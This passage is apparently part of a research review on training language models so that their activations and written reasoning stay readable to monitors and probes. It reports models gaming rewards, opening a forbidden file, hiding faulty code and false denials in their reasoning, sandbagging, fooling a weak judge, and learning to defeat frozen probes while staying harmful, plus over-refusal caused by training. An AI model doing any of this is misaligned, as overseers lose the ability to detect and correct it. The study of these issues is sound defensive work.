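Dingeto then trained new verbalizers and reconstructors on these models' activations. The verbalizers' output gave the designated facts correctly almost every time, and no private codes appeared. In one scenario, designating a single fact was enough to prevent the codes. Dingeto had expected the codes to move to the other facts and doesn't isolate why they didn't.

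This was an easy test of capacity, because the three facts, drawn from 20 names, 12 places and 12 objects, amount to about 11.5 bits, and the hidden state has 256 dimensions.

### Costs on a pretrained model

In the harder test, Dingeto continued pretraining Pythia-160M, a language model with 160 million parameters, on 500 million tokens with heads attached to the sixth layer, which has 768 dimensions. The heads had two kinds of target. *Presence* is whether each of $K$ common content words occurs in the last 64 tokens, and *identity* is which of those words, if any, stood eight positions back.

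Perplexity is $e$ raised to the power of the loss, so an increase of $\Delta$ nats multiplies it by $e^\Delta$. The AUC in the table is for fresh probes that detect whether designated words are present. "Balanced" training gives more weight to examples in which a word is present.

| Training | Weight $w$ | Added loss (nats) | Change in perplexity | AUC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No heads (control) | none | 0 | 0 | 0.77–0.80 |
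| 8 words, unbalanced | 1.0 | 0.047 | +4.8% | 1.00 |
| 64 words, unbalanced | 1.0 | 0.064 | +6.6% | 0.95–0.97 |
| 64 words, balanced | 0.1 | 0.010 | +1.0% | 0.97–0.99 |
| 512 words, balanced | 1.0 | 0.14–0.20 | +15% to +22% | 0.97–0.99 |

For 64 balanced targets, the 95 per cent interval for the added loss runs from −0.015 to +0.034 nats, or from a 1.5 per cent fall in perplexity to a 3.5 per cent rise. The added loss may therefore be zero, or it may be more than three times the estimate.

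The run with 512 words also used ten times the weight, which may explain part of its much greater degradation. Dingeto didn't test 512 balanced words at $w=0.1$, so it isn't clear how much of the degradation is avoidable.

Four runs with 64 unbalanced targets show how noisy the added loss is. As $w$ fell from 1.0 to 0.3, 0.1 and 0.03, the added loss went from 0.064 to 0.027, 0.052 and −0.003 nats. Lowering $w$ shouldn't raise it, so single runs probably vary by a few hundredths of a nat for other reasons. A nonlinear head gave about the same AUC as the linear one, but its measured added loss was 0.09 nats, also much more than 0.010.

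The kind of target mattered more than the weight. At $w=0.03$, fresh probes still identified the word eight positions back with 95 per cent accuracy, compared with 12 per cent for the control. With unbalanced presence targets, the AUC had already fallen to about 0.80 at $w=0.3$, no better than the control.

### A head that always answered "absent"

The first attempt with 512 words reached a low training loss but made nothing readable. Most of those words are rare, so a head can reach a low loss by always predicting "absent". As with the rare alarm described earlier, learning to detect these words barely lowers the loss further, by at most 0.056 for a word that occurs in 1 per cent of passages.

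Balancing multiplies the loss on passages that contain the word by the inverse of its frequency, up to a factor of 100. In this example, any constant answer then has a loss of at least 1.38, so detecting the word reduces the loss by up to 25 times as much as before. Balancing raised the AUC for all 512 words to between 0.97 and 0.99. It also fixed the 64-word case at $w=0.1$, where the AUC had been about 0.80.

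The first attempt failed, though the training loss alone would have suggested that it had worked. Dingeto found the failure by fitting new linear probes to the activations on held-out text and measuring their AUC on a separate part of that text. A probe that always gives the same answer has an AUC of 0.5, however rare the word is.

Calculating the head's own AUC would also have revealed this fault. But a head and a model that train together can adapt to each other, as the verbalizer and reconstructor did, so only a separately fitted probe shows whether an outside reader can find the content. All of Dingeto's readability figures come from such probes.

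### Readability needs upkeep

Developers usually train a language model further after pretraining, and the designated content may not stay readable if they drop the heads during that training. To test this, Dingeto took the model trained with 64 balanced targets and fine-tuned it on 131 million tokens of web text, using only the language-modelling loss. The table shows what newly trained probes could read at each stage.

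| Fine-tuning step | Presence (AUC), RECAP | Identity (accuracy), RECAP | Presence (AUC), control | Identity (accuracy), control |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.98–0.99 | 99% | 0.77–0.80 | 12% |
| 250 | 0.83–0.85 | 32% | 0.77–0.80 | 15% |
| 1,000 | 0.81–0.82 | 18% | 0.77–0.80 | 12% |
| 2,000 | 0.79–0.81 | 17% | 0.77–0.79 | 14% |

Fine-tuning without the head loss removed most of the benefit within 250 steps, or about 16 million tokens, compared with the 500 million used in RECAP's training. Fine-tuning on new text from the original source gave almost the same result, so the cause was the missing head loss, not the change of text.

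Once RECAP's heads were gone, even new linear probes failed, which is worse than what happens with drift. The content might still be stored in a nonlinear form, but an operator with a linear probe couldn't read it. Dingeto also studied drift in the small story models, where 1,500 steps of further training reduced the accuracy of old probes almost to chance. A linear map with an offset, fitted to about 7,000 pairs of old and new activations, fully restored the probes, so the information was still there. A rotation alone recovered only about half of the loss. In Duan's tests on larger models, new probes recovered most of the lost performance, and Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity*, found the same after training a model against its probes.

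Drift and lost readability can also occur together. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026), reinforcement learning on a coding task reduced an old probe's score from 0.864 to 0.714, while the score of a probe refitted at each checkpoint fell only to 0.792. Checking only the old probe would overestimate the loss of readability by about a factor of two.

Content that helps a model predict text may stay readable without an auxiliary objective. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) tracked 12 linguistic properties through the pretraining of two larger Pythia models. They measured how strongly the language-modelling loss depended on the directions that probes use to read each property. For parts of speech, this dependence peaked early and then declined, but it stayed above the control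 level while the property remained readable. For some other properties, it rose again later, and they suggest that learning may need continual reinforcement. These results are consistent with the rapid decay of designated content that does little to reduce the main loss, but they don't prove that the main loss maintains the properties they tracked.

Dingeto tried to maintain readability by applying the head loss on only every tenth fine-tuning step, which takes about a tenth of the compute of using the heads continuously. After 2,000 steps, identity accuracy was still 89 per cent. The presence AUC was 0.85 for the more common half of the words and 0.90 for the rest, so the model kept only about 40 to 55 per cent of its advantage over the control. Dingeto didn't measure how much this intermittent training affected the language-modelling loss.

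Restoring readability later would probably take longer than maintaining it. In the original training at $w=0.1$, the identity head was still near chance after 400 steps. An operator who depends on designated content should therefore make sure that every later stage of training includes the heads.

### Checking explanations against a probe

Readable content lets an auditor compare the claims in an explanation with what a probe finds in the activation. In the story test, Dingeto fitted one probe for each fact and flagged any claim that conflicted with a probe's answer if that answer had more than 90 per cent confidence. The monitor left a claim unchecked if no answer reached that confidence.

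Without RECAP, the verbalizer made 1,200 claims about the three facts that had already appeared, and 733 of them were false. The monitor flagged only 27 claims, all of them false. It could check just 37 per cent of the claims because the place and object could no longer be read reliably. With RECAP, it could check every claim.

In the RECAP run, none of the claims the monitor checked were false, so this result shows better coverage but doesn't test detection. The verbalizer still invented the activity and ending, and 706 of its 800 claims about them were false. The monitor checked none of these, because the activation couldn't contain facts that the story hadn't reached.

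The Pythia experiment does test detection, using a fresh probe that ranked true claims about designated words above false ones with an AUC of 0.965, compared with 0.823 for the control. At one threshold, the probe flagged 93 per cent of false claims, and 87 per cent of its flags were correct. With RECAP, 44 per cent of the words the verbalizer stated were in the text, compared with 6 per cent for the control, but a probe that found the same share of the words was right about 80 per cent of the time.

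Dingeto then simulated an attacker who replaces a true word in an explanation with one that is absent from the text. A random replacement lowered the reconstruction score by 0.173, but the replacement that best preserved the score lowered it by only 0.022, so anyone who relied on the score would probably miss it. The table shows how well the probes distinguished these false claims from true ones.

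| How the attacker chooses the false word | AUC with RECAP | AUC of control |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At random | 0.993 | 0.729 |
| To preserve the reconstruction score | 0.952 | 0.508 |
| To fool the probe as well | 0.909 | 0.242 |

The attacker could edit the explanation but not the activation, so these results don't cover a model that learns to hide content from the probe.

These claims also don't require a monitor, because anyone with the text can check whether a word occurs in the last 64 tokens. The method would be more useful for facts that engineers can label during training but operators can't observe later, such as the tank's temperature if a thermometer is available only during training. Dingeto's experiments don't include such a case.

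### Readable but not used

The largest limitation for oversight is that the model barely used the designated content, even though it was stored and readable. When Dingeto replaced activations at the layer that RECAP had trained, a test called *patching*, the measure of behaviour changed by only about 0.003. An operator who read a designated "plan" in such a model could be reading a record that doesn't influence what the model does.

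RECAP also gave no benefit for content that Dingeto hadn't designated. For the next 64 words in order of frequency, the probe's AUC against random false claims was 0.66 with RECAP and 0.70 without it. In the story models, designating some facts made the others less readable, though this didn't happen in Pythia. Engineers therefore have to choose the content before training, as with the head that tracked the red ball.

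The evidence is limited. Dingeto is the paper's only author, and Pythia-160M is tiny by current standards. The estimates of how much balanced targets increase the loss come from three seeds, but the maintenance tests and the story monitor used one seed each. The decay without heads is still large enough to take seriously. The loss increase of 0.010 nats is much less certain and may not apply to a large model.

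### Other ways to train readable content into a model

*SIM-CoT* (2025), a method for models that reason in hidden vectors instead of words, also seems to help only with the content it targets. It trains a decoder to turn each vector into the matching step of a written solution. The model doesn't need the decoder to produce answers, but people can use it to read the reasoning.

*Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, 2026) tested whether decoded text shows that a model changed its answer because of a hint in the question. On maths problems, a monitor that read the decoded text had an AUC of about 0.83, compared with 0.81 for one that saw only the answer and 0.90 for an activation probe. On everyday questions, the decoder produced the same uninformative phrase about "People" at every step. The decoder was trained to produce steps from ordinary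 solutions, not to report reliance on hints, so this resembles RECAP's failure on undesignated words. The probe was also unreliable on an unfamiliar set of everyday questions, where its AUC fell from about 0.78 to 0.53.

A model can be made to use its readable content by placing that content on the path to the output. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, do this in Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters from the company Guide Labs. Just before the output layer, they replace the hidden state with a sum,

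$$\bar h = \sum_i k_i K_i + \hat u + \varepsilon,$$

where $k_i$ is the activation of a named concept, between 0 and 1, and $K_i$ is the vector for that concept. The term $\hat u$ is a similar sum over unnamed concepts that the model learns by itself, and $\varepsilon$ is whatever remains. The output layer is linear, so each concept makes an exact contribution to the score of each possible word. If $k_i$ is 0.5 and the concept's vector adds 2 to a word's score at full strength, the concept contributes 1, and setting $k_i$ to zero removes that contribution.

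As in RECAP, an auxiliary loss trains the named concepts to match outside labels. Another model supplied these labels, which cover 33,732 concepts and indicate only that a concept occurs somewhere in a passage. The loss therefore uses the probability that it occurs at least once,

$$1-\prod_t (1-k_{i,t}),$$

where $t$ runs over the hidden tokens that the model has to predict. Three tokens with activations of 0.5 give a probability of 0.875.

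This design ensures that the output uses the named concepts, but doesn't determine how much. Much of the prediction can come from the unnamed concepts, and Madsen and colleagues' main measure of how much the output depends on concepts counts both kinds. The main loss can also lead a named concept to encode information that its label doesn't describe. To limit this, Madsen and colleagues replace some of the model's concept activations with the true labels during training.

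Madsen and colleagues report that the concepts reduce performance by a small amount that doesn't grow with scale. Steerling-8B's average benchmark score is within about 10 per cent of the averages for similar-sized models that used 2 to 16 times as much compute. Other developers trained those models with different methods and data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the concepts.

Their smaller experiments compare models with and without the concept layer. Loss fell faster with added compute when the layer was present, which might suggest that the layer's harm to performance disappears at scale. But the layer makes up 89 per cent of a model with a 10-million-parameter core and only 4 per cent of Steerling-8B. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that the layer's large share of the smallest models probably exaggerates the improvement. A better estimate would require a second 8-billion-parameter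 model, trained on the same data without the concept layer.

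## Putting the monitored signal into the training objective

RECAP and Steerling-8B train an internal signal to match labels from outside the model. Engineers can also train on a monitor's output to change what the model does, for instance by penalising the model whenever a probe detects a harmful answer. Both objectives add to the loss a term computed from a probe or head, but only the first trains the signal to be accurate.

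### Rewarding accuracy or penalising the reading

Suppose a linear head produces the reading $r = c^\top h$ from the hidden state $h$, and $t$ is the true value of the quantity it should measure. The two kinds of loss push the hidden state in different ways:

| Objective | Loss | Gradient at $h$ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Make the reading accurate | $\tfrac12(r-t)^2$ | $(r-t)\,c$ |
| Make the reading low | $\tfrac12\lambda r^2$ | $\lambda r\,c$ |

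The first row is the auxiliary loss from earlier, whose gradient is zero when the reading is correct. The second gradient doesn't contain $t$, so it is zero when the reading is zero, whatever the true value is.

Suppose the tank controller's main loss is $\tfrac12(t-1)^2$, where $t$ is the excess temperature. This loss is lowest when the tank runs one degree too hot. The hidden state encodes $t$ with strength $g$, which starts at 1, so a probe reads $gt$. To make the controller run cooler, the engineer adds the penalty $\tfrac12(gt)^2$.

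Training can reduce the penalty by lowering either $t$ or $g$, but only lowering $t$ raises the main loss. With the same learning rate for both, the excess temperature first falls to about three quarters of a degree, then climbs back to one degree as $g$ shrinks to zero, so the probe reads normal even though the tank is hot.

Refitting the probe to the true temperature after each step keeps the penalty acting on the controller's behaviour, and the excess temperature settles at half a degree. But the penalty still pushes $g$ down, and if $g$ reaches zero, a new probe can't recover the signal. Refitting therefore works only while something else keeps the signal in the hidden state, such as the main objective or a penalty for changing the model.

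### Frozen and refitted probes

In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, Libon and colleagues (2026) compared frozen and refitted probes in language models. They note that in earlier experiments, training against a detector sometimes stopped it from detecting the unwanted behaviour without removing the behaviour.

Their models write answers during training, and one or more probes score the activations $h_t$ at each token. A score $z_k(h_t)$ above zero means that probe $k$ detects the unwanted property. The loss is

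$$L = \frac{1}{|\mathcal T|}\sum_{t\in\mathcal T}\sum_k \max\big(0,\,1+z_k(h_t)\big) + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\text{base}}\,\|\,p_\theta\big),$$

where $\mathcal T$ is the set of answer tokens. The first term is a *hinge loss*. A score of 0.5 adds 1.5 to the sum, while a score of −1 or lower adds nothing, so the loss stops pushing once the activations are safely on the permitted side. The second term penalises the model for departing from the base model's predictions on ordinary requests. Libon and colleagues either froze the probes or continued fitting them to labelled examples after every update to the model.

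The harmfulness experiments trained Mistral 7B Instruct, which has no built-in moderation, and a version of Llama 3 8B Instruct without its usual refusals. With frozen probes, the probe loss fell to zero, but harmfulness stayed above 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. Training with refitted probes reduced harmfulness substantially.

The hinge loss doesn't specify what a good answer looks like, and at most 1 per cent of responses at the checkpoints chosen for analysis were explicit refusals. Many others reinterpreted the request. For example, one model answered a question about making a bomb with a recipe for chicken fajitas. Some answers were empty or garbled, especially from Mistral. These answers are harmless, but a user with a legitimate question would learn nothing from them and wouldn't know that the model had declined.

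Libon and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B for honesty and measured how often its answers matched its stated beliefs under pressure to contradict them. The score rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with one linear probe, 0.70 with 16 nonlinear probes and 0.75 with several linear probes. These answers stayed coherent. The test had only 100 prompts, so the ranking of the three probe setups is uncertain. The researchers also chose checkpoints by their scores on the same test, which probably inflated all three gains.

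The chosen checkpoints also had to keep at least 95 per cent of the base model's average score on three tests of knowledge, mathematics and instruction following. They lost little of these abilities, partly because the researchers excluded checkpoints that lost more.

Finally, they fitted new linear probes to see whether the properties were still readable.

| Model state | Mistral, harmfulness (AUC) | Llama, harmfulness (AUC) | Qwen, dishonesty (AUC) |
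| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| After training against one linear probe | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| After training against 16 nonlinear probes | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.99 |

The new probes worked almost as well as before. Wehner and Fritz had found the same for toxicity. In the tank example's terms, something kept $g$ from shrinking to zero. The KL penalty may have helped, and a language model also needs to recognise a harmful request to avoid answering it harmfully. A property that the model doesn't otherwise need might survive less well.

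### Gradients through the probe

An operator who already has a probe in use also needs to know whether that probe still works. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, tested this and found that it depends on how the probe's score enters training. If $\rho(z)$ is the penalty for a score $z$ on generated text $\tau$, the gradient of the expected penalty has two parts:

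$$\mathbb E\big[\rho(z)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(\tau)\big] + \mathbb E\big[\rho'(z)\,\nabla_\theta z\big].$$

The first part makes text with a high penalty less likely. The second changes the activations so that the same text gets a lower score. Libon and colleagues' method includes the second part because it passes gradients through the probe. Using the score only as a reward leaves that part out. Even then, the activations can change as the model learns, so Fel and colleagues also tried computing the reward from a frozen model that reads the trained model's text.

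The first test was a number puzzle in which Qwen3.5-9B could find the target number by opening a forbidden file. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the share of attempts in which the model opened the file rose from about 15 per cent to 100 per cent within ten updates. Penalising the probe's score nearly eliminated the behaviour, and the model solved 96 to 98 per cent of puzzles honestly.

The original probe's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on forbidden and permitted actions, where 0.5 is chance) was 0.98 before training. It fell to 0.57 when gradients passed through the probe, but only to 0.87–0.90 when they didn't. Fresh probes reached at least 0.97 in every case.

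Fel and colleagues then repeated the harmfulness experiment. Their frozen-copy reward used the difference between the average activations for harmful and safe answers instead of a fitted probe. The table shows the checkpoint they selected for each method, and the last column gives the AUC of the probe fitted before training.

| Model and training | Harmfulness | Safe prompts answered | Unseen safe prompts answered | Original probe's AUC |
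| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral, before | 0.70 | 98% | 91% | 0.87 |
| Mistral, gradient through probe | 0.16 | 98% | 91% | 0.64 |
| Mistral, reward from frozen copy | 0.01 | 80% | 67% | 0.84 |
| Llama, before | 0.71 | 98% | 89% | 0.87 |
| Llama, gradient through probe | 0.19 | 90% | 86% | 0.52 |
| Llama, reward from frozen copy | 0.01 | 86% | 81% | 0.85 |

The frozen copy looks better on harmfulness and monitoring, but it made the models refuse harmless requests more often. Fel and colleagues required checkpoints to answer at least 80 per cent of safe prompts, and Mistral only just met that minimum. On safe prompts they hadn't used to select checkpoints, Mistral answered 67 per cent.

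The original probe kept an AUC of 0.84 to 0.86 when it was used as a reward on the model being trained, so the frozen copy wasn't essential for preserving it. To isolate the effect of the gradient, Fel and colleagues took a loss that acted only on the output and added a hinge loss through the probe. This lowered the original probe's AUC by 0.15 on Mistral, to 0.67, and by 0.10 on Llama, to 0.74. Each harmfulness setting was run only once, but the puzzle results, averaged over three runs, point the same way.

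After a longer run of 400 updates on Mistral with gradients passing through the probe, the original probe's AUC was 0.30, so it usually ranked harmful answers below safe ones. Newly trained probes still reached 0.83 to 0.87. When the rewards came from a frozen copy of the model, longer training left the original probe reliable on Llama, within 0.03 of a control at every layer, but it lost more in Mistral's last layers. The answers still deteriorated into long moralising passages or repeated refusals, which received low harmfulness scores. A frozen copy prevents training from changing the activations that determine the reward, but the model can still learn to write poor text that is rewarded.

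The two studies use "monitorable" in different senses. Libon and colleagues' main test fits a new probe, while Fel and colleagues also reuse the original one. They propose reporting five levels of monitoring: the original probe, a refitted linear probe, a nonlinear probe at the same layer, a probe at another layer, and a separate model. A company that can't refit its probes after training should rely only on results for the original probe.

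### Written reasoning

Many language models write out a *chain of thought* before answering, and a person or another model can read it to check for misbehaviour. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) explain in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that, in the usual transformer design, any sufficiently long series of dependent reasoning steps has to pass through this text. The text must therefore carry information that the model uses, but it need not be understandable to people.

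A reward based only on the final answer doesn't directly constrain the chain of thought, so two chains that lead to the same answer get the same reward, even if one is clear and the other omits the reason for a suspicious step. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, a talk published by FAR.AI, the speaker warns that extensive reinforcement learning could make the chain of thought drift from legible English. Rewarding chains that look good to a monitor could also make monitoring less reliable.

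Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, try to make the chain more informative without rewarding any monitor's verdict. For each prompt $x$, the model writes $n$ chains $z_1,\dots,z_n$, each followed by an output. The reward for chain $z_i$ with output $o_i$ is

$$r_i = \frac{1}{|o_i|}\left[\log\pi(o_i\mid x,z_i) - \log\Big(\frac1n\sum_{k=1}^n\pi(o_i\mid x,z_k)\Big)\right],$$

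where $|o_i|$ is the output's length. This estimates *mutual information*, which here means how much the chain reveals about the output beyond what the prompt already reveals. Suppose a one-token output has a probability of 0.8 after its own chain and 0.1 after each of three others. The average is 0.275, so the reward is ln(0.8/0.275), or 1.07. If the output has a probability of 0.8 after all four chains, the reward is zero, because reading the chain wouldn't help a monitor predict that output.

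Anwar and colleagues concentrate training on the less informative chains by capping the rewards of the top quarter. They also add a penalty, based on the χ² divergence, that keeps the outputs following a given chain close to the original model's. Without this penalty, the model could satisfy the objective by giving words private meanings.

This objective is close to rewarding accuracy, because the chain has to match something outside itself, the model's output. But training can also change that output. A model can become easier to monitor by *revelation*, where it describes what it was already doing, or by *replacement*, where it changes both its reasoning and its behaviour.

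The researchers tested the method on three models. Two had induced faults, and their reasoning concealed their misbehaviour. One of these wrote programs that passed the visible tests but failed hidden ones, and the other denied product defects to customers. The third model, which had no induced fault, answered prompts from three safety benchmarks, and a monitor read part of its reasoning to predict whether the final answer would be safe.

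| Model and test | What the monitor's score measures | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B, coding | faulty programs flagged | 1.4% | 37.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, coding | other programs flagged | 2.9% | 3.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, customer support | false denials flagged | 39.5% | 93.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, HarmBench | balanced accuracy | 63.8% | 74.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, StrongREJECT | balanced accuracy | 68.1% | 73.4% |
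| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, SORRY-Bench | balanced accuracy | 64.5% | 69.8% |

The coding model also wrote fewer faulty programs, meaning ones that passed the visible tests but failed the hidden ones. Their share fell from 86.3 to 26.6 per cent, and the share of programs that passed both rose from 11.2 to 48.6 per cent. The share that were faulty and missed by the monitor fell from about 85 to 17 per cent, mostly because the model wrote fewer faulty programs and less because the monitor got better at detecting them. Without the penalty on changed outputs, the monitor caught 54.5 per cent of faulty programs but also flagged 20.1 per cent of the others.

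The balanced accuracy of a probe on the model's activations also rose on HarmBench, from 71.4 to 80.2 per cent, so the probe remained better than the text monitor.

Anwar and colleagues also tested whether the method could repair reasoning that training for brevity had made less clear. They first trained GPT-OSS-120B to reason more briefly, which lowered another model's ratings of its reasoning chains for clarity and completeness. On the science test GPQA-Diamond, the average rating fell from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4. They report that post-training recovered 56 per cent of this loss and kept 80 per cent of the token savings. But in another comparison in the paper, the repaired model scored 3.465, slightly below the 3.48 reported before the repair. These scores probably come from separate rating runs, and the discrepancy makes the size of the recovery uncertain.

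The table gives task accuracy, using the looser of two limits on changes to the output.

| Model | GPQA-Diamond | MMLU-Pro | AIME |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 50.4% | 78.6% | 77.9% |
| Original, then monitorability training | 49.6% | 79.0% | 80.8% |
| Shortened reasoning | 44.3% | 75.5% | 58.8% |
| Shortened, then monitorability training | 46.6% | 76.7% | 64.2% |

Monitorability training didn't noticeably harm accuracy, but the original model's reasoning on GPQA-Diamond grew from an average of 71 sentences to 115, so answers would take more computing time. The evidence that answers depended more on the reasoning was also weak. The share of shortened chains with at least one passage that clearly affected the answer rose from 37.4 to 41.9 per cent, an increase well within the uncertainty of the estimates.

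### Ordinary reinforcement learning

Training sometimes makes chains of thought easier to monitor without a special objective. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, found that this depends strongly on the training data. They trained Qwen3-4B and a smaller DeepSeek model with rewards only for correct answers and proper formatting. In their tests, they gave the models hints or other cues, and a monitor read the reasoning to judge whether the cues had influenced the models. The score is the share of influenced cases that the monitor detects multiplied by the share of uninfluenced cases that it correctly clears.

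| Training data | Largest gain in steps 0–300 | Further gain in steps 300–800 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All domains | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Following instructions | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| All except following instructions | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Code | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Mathematics | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science | 0.06 | 0.00 |

These figures favour the early phase because they measure early gains from the starting point to the best early checkpoint, and later gains from that peak. Even so, training only on mathematics or science brought no further improvement after 300 steps. Training Qwen3-4B on science made it considerably harder to monitor on code and on tests for deliberately concealed ability.

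Better task performance didn't reliably make the models easier to monitor. Xiong and colleagues attribute the gains mainly to more predictable responses and more attention to the prompt, rather than to the reasoning having more influence on the answer. A developer can't assume that a chain of thought will become more informative as the model improves. Adding instruction-following data may help, even late in training. Qwen3-4B's best score was 0.639 when it trained on the other domains first and then on instruction following, compared with 0.542 without the instruction data, though the two-stage version also trained for longer.

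### Confessions

Developers can also train a separate channel for reporting misbehaviour instead of training the chain of thought. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking that writes a confession after its main answer. The confession lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty. That score doesn't affect the reward for the main answer, so the model loses no reward by admitting that it cheated.

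In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the average probability that the model broke its instructions and didn't confess was 4.4 per cent. The share of violations that went unconfessed is a different figure, which depends on how often the model broke its instructions. It would be 22 per cent if the model broke them in 20 per cent of cases, and about 9 per cent if it broke them in half.

The reward model can't always tell whether a confession is true, so the model might learn to deceive it. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, argue that telling the truth is usually easier than deceiving the reward model. Suppose a model has a 10 per cent chance of solving a programming task properly and a 50 per cent chance of fooling the task's grader. Cheating earns more reward on the task. But once the model has cheated, it can easily show how. If the reward model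 accepts false denials half the time and honest confessions more often than that, honesty earns more reward for the confession.

OpenAI tested this by training both the main answers and the confessions against a weak judge that was bad at counting words. The model learned to write false word counts beside its sentences, and the judge became worse at detecting failures in the main answers. The confessions became more accurate and eventually admitted nearly all such failures. This is encouraging, but a wrong word count is easy to admit and verify, while sabotage spread across a large program might be much harder to confirm.

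Barak and colleagues also found that training made confessions less complete on one test of deliberate underperformance. The model usually admitted giving wrong answers but did not say that it gave them to avoid failing a condition for deployment. They caution that a model may honestly answer the questions people ask and still not reveal problems they haven't thought to ask about. A chain of thought sometimes reveals such problems, and on many tests a monitor did better with the chain than with the confession.

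### The case for leaving oversight signals out of training

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2025) calls training on interpretability tools "the most forbidden technique". His rule, quoted in Long's *Can Reasoning Models Avoid the Most Forbidden Technique*, is to train only on a model's final output, never on its method or on the tools used to analyse that method. People use those tools to tell when a model is misbehaving, and training on them teaches the model to defeat them.

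The strongest argument for the rule is that training against a monitor can make its results weaker evidence of safety. Suppose 20 per cent of newly trained models have a dangerous flaw that ordinary tests miss. A monitor that played no part in training flags 90 per cent of the flawed models and 5 per cent of the others. About 2.6 per cent of the models it clears are flawed. Now suppose that training against the monitor reduces the share of flawed models to 5 per cent but leaves the monitor unable to distinguish them from the rest. About 5 per cent of cleared models are then flawed. The average model is safer, but an operator who deploys only cleared models is more likely to deploy a flawed one.

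Fitting a fresh probe only partly answers this argument, because it needs labelled examples of the misbehaviour, and operators may have none for the most serious or best-concealed kinds. Repeatedly training against interpretability tools could also make the problem worse. The post *Don't you mean the most conditionally forbidden technique* compares this to natural selection, in which the behaviour that the tools can't detect would survive.

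Some developers take a similar approach to chains of thought. Barak and colleagues write that in training, OpenAI puts no pressure on its models' chains of thought beyond what helps them do the task, but trains a separate output, the confession, for honesty.

However, a monitored signal can deteriorate even when developers don't train on it. Training GPT-OSS-120B to give shorter answers made its reasoning less informative, even though no monitor penalized that reasoning. Earlier experiments also found that ordinary fine-tuning can remove readable content or make an existing probe unreliable. A strict rule against training on oversight signals would prohibit repairs such as Anwar and colleagues' method, although that method doesn't train on a monitor's verdict.

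The choice depends on how well monitors that played no part in training detect the misbehaviour that remains afterwards. In the example where 5 per cent of models are flawed, if a monitor still flagged 90 per cent of the flawed ones, only about 0.6 per cent of the models it cleared would be flawed. The main results of the two probe studies do not settle whether a monitor would still detect that many, because both studies test probes mostly on stored examples of harmful and safe answers. A probe could do well on those but miss the harmful answers the trained model still writes.

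A better test would start with models that have known flaws and train matched groups, one on final outputs alone, one on rewards from a frozen copy, and one through refitted probes. A separate team would hold back several monitors and some kinds of misbehaviour until training ended, then compare detection among models that misbehave equally often. Fel and colleagues made a partial comparison on Mistral. Two methods that trained on judgements of the output left the original probe's AUC at 0.86 and 0.87 and reduced harmfulness to 0.25 and 0.27. Training with the frozen copy left the AUC slightly lower, at 0.84, but reduced harmfulness to 0.01.

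If the held-back monitors did equally well in all the groups, even after long training and in large models, there would be little reason to forbid training on the signal. If they missed more of the remaining misbehaviour in the groups trained on probe scores, Mowshowitz's rule would be justified for those methods, even if fresh probes still worked on stored examples. For written reasoning, the comparison also needs a group given the same further training without any monitorability objective, since further training alone may make the reasoning less informative.

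## What a preserved channel costs and what it is worth

Preserving a channel usually costs a little on every interaction, while most of the benefit comes when something goes wrong. An engineer can use the same account for every method. Over $N$ interactions, the channel's net value is

$$V = N(\pi\,\Delta r\,H + qG - c) + D - R\,\Delta A - F.$$

The benefits are:

- **Problems caught.** A share $\pi$ of interactions contain a problem. The channel raises the monitor's recall (the share of problems it flags) by $\Delta r$, and each extra catch avoids harm worth $H$.
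- **Robustness.** An input fails in a share $q$ of interactions, and the channel saves $G$ each time.
- **Diagnosis.** Engineers save time worth $D$ when they trace faults.

The costs are the performance lost per interaction with all inputs present ($c$), reviewing $\Delta A$ extra flags at $R$ each, and a total $F$ for training compute, labels and upkeep. Capacity is counted within $c$ and $F$. The channel takes up space in the network, which can raise $c$ if the network stays the same size. The expense of enlarging the network goes into $F$.

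| Method | Performance with all inputs | Extra computing | Labels | Upkeep |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Input dropout | usually slightly lower | almost none | none | keep some dropout in later training |
| Auxiliary loss | lower, unchanged or higher | usually a small head | values of the signal | keep the head's loss in later training |
| Second task | lower, unchanged or higher | training on the second task's data | answers to the second task | keep its data in the training mixture |
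| Probe on a finished model | unchanged | a pass over the labelled examples | examples of the problem | recheck accuracy and threshold after each update |
| Training on a probe's score | can fall, for example through more refusals | scoring, and often refitting, during training | examples of the problem | test with probes that played no part in training |

The term $c$ is hard to fill in because researchers report it in points of accuracy or perplexity, which cannot be converted to harm at a fixed rate. It is also often uncertain, as it was for RECAP.

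### An illustrative monitoring decision

The figures in this example are invented. A system handles 1,000,000 interactions a month, and 1 in 10,000 contains a problem. Preserving a channel would raise the monitor's recall from 30 to 90 per cent and leave the false-alarm rate at 1 per cent.

| Per month | Without the channel | With the channel |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Problems caught | 30 | 90 |
| Problems missed | 70 | 10 |
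| False alarms | 9,999 | 9,999 |
| Flags reviewed per problem caught | 334 | 112 |

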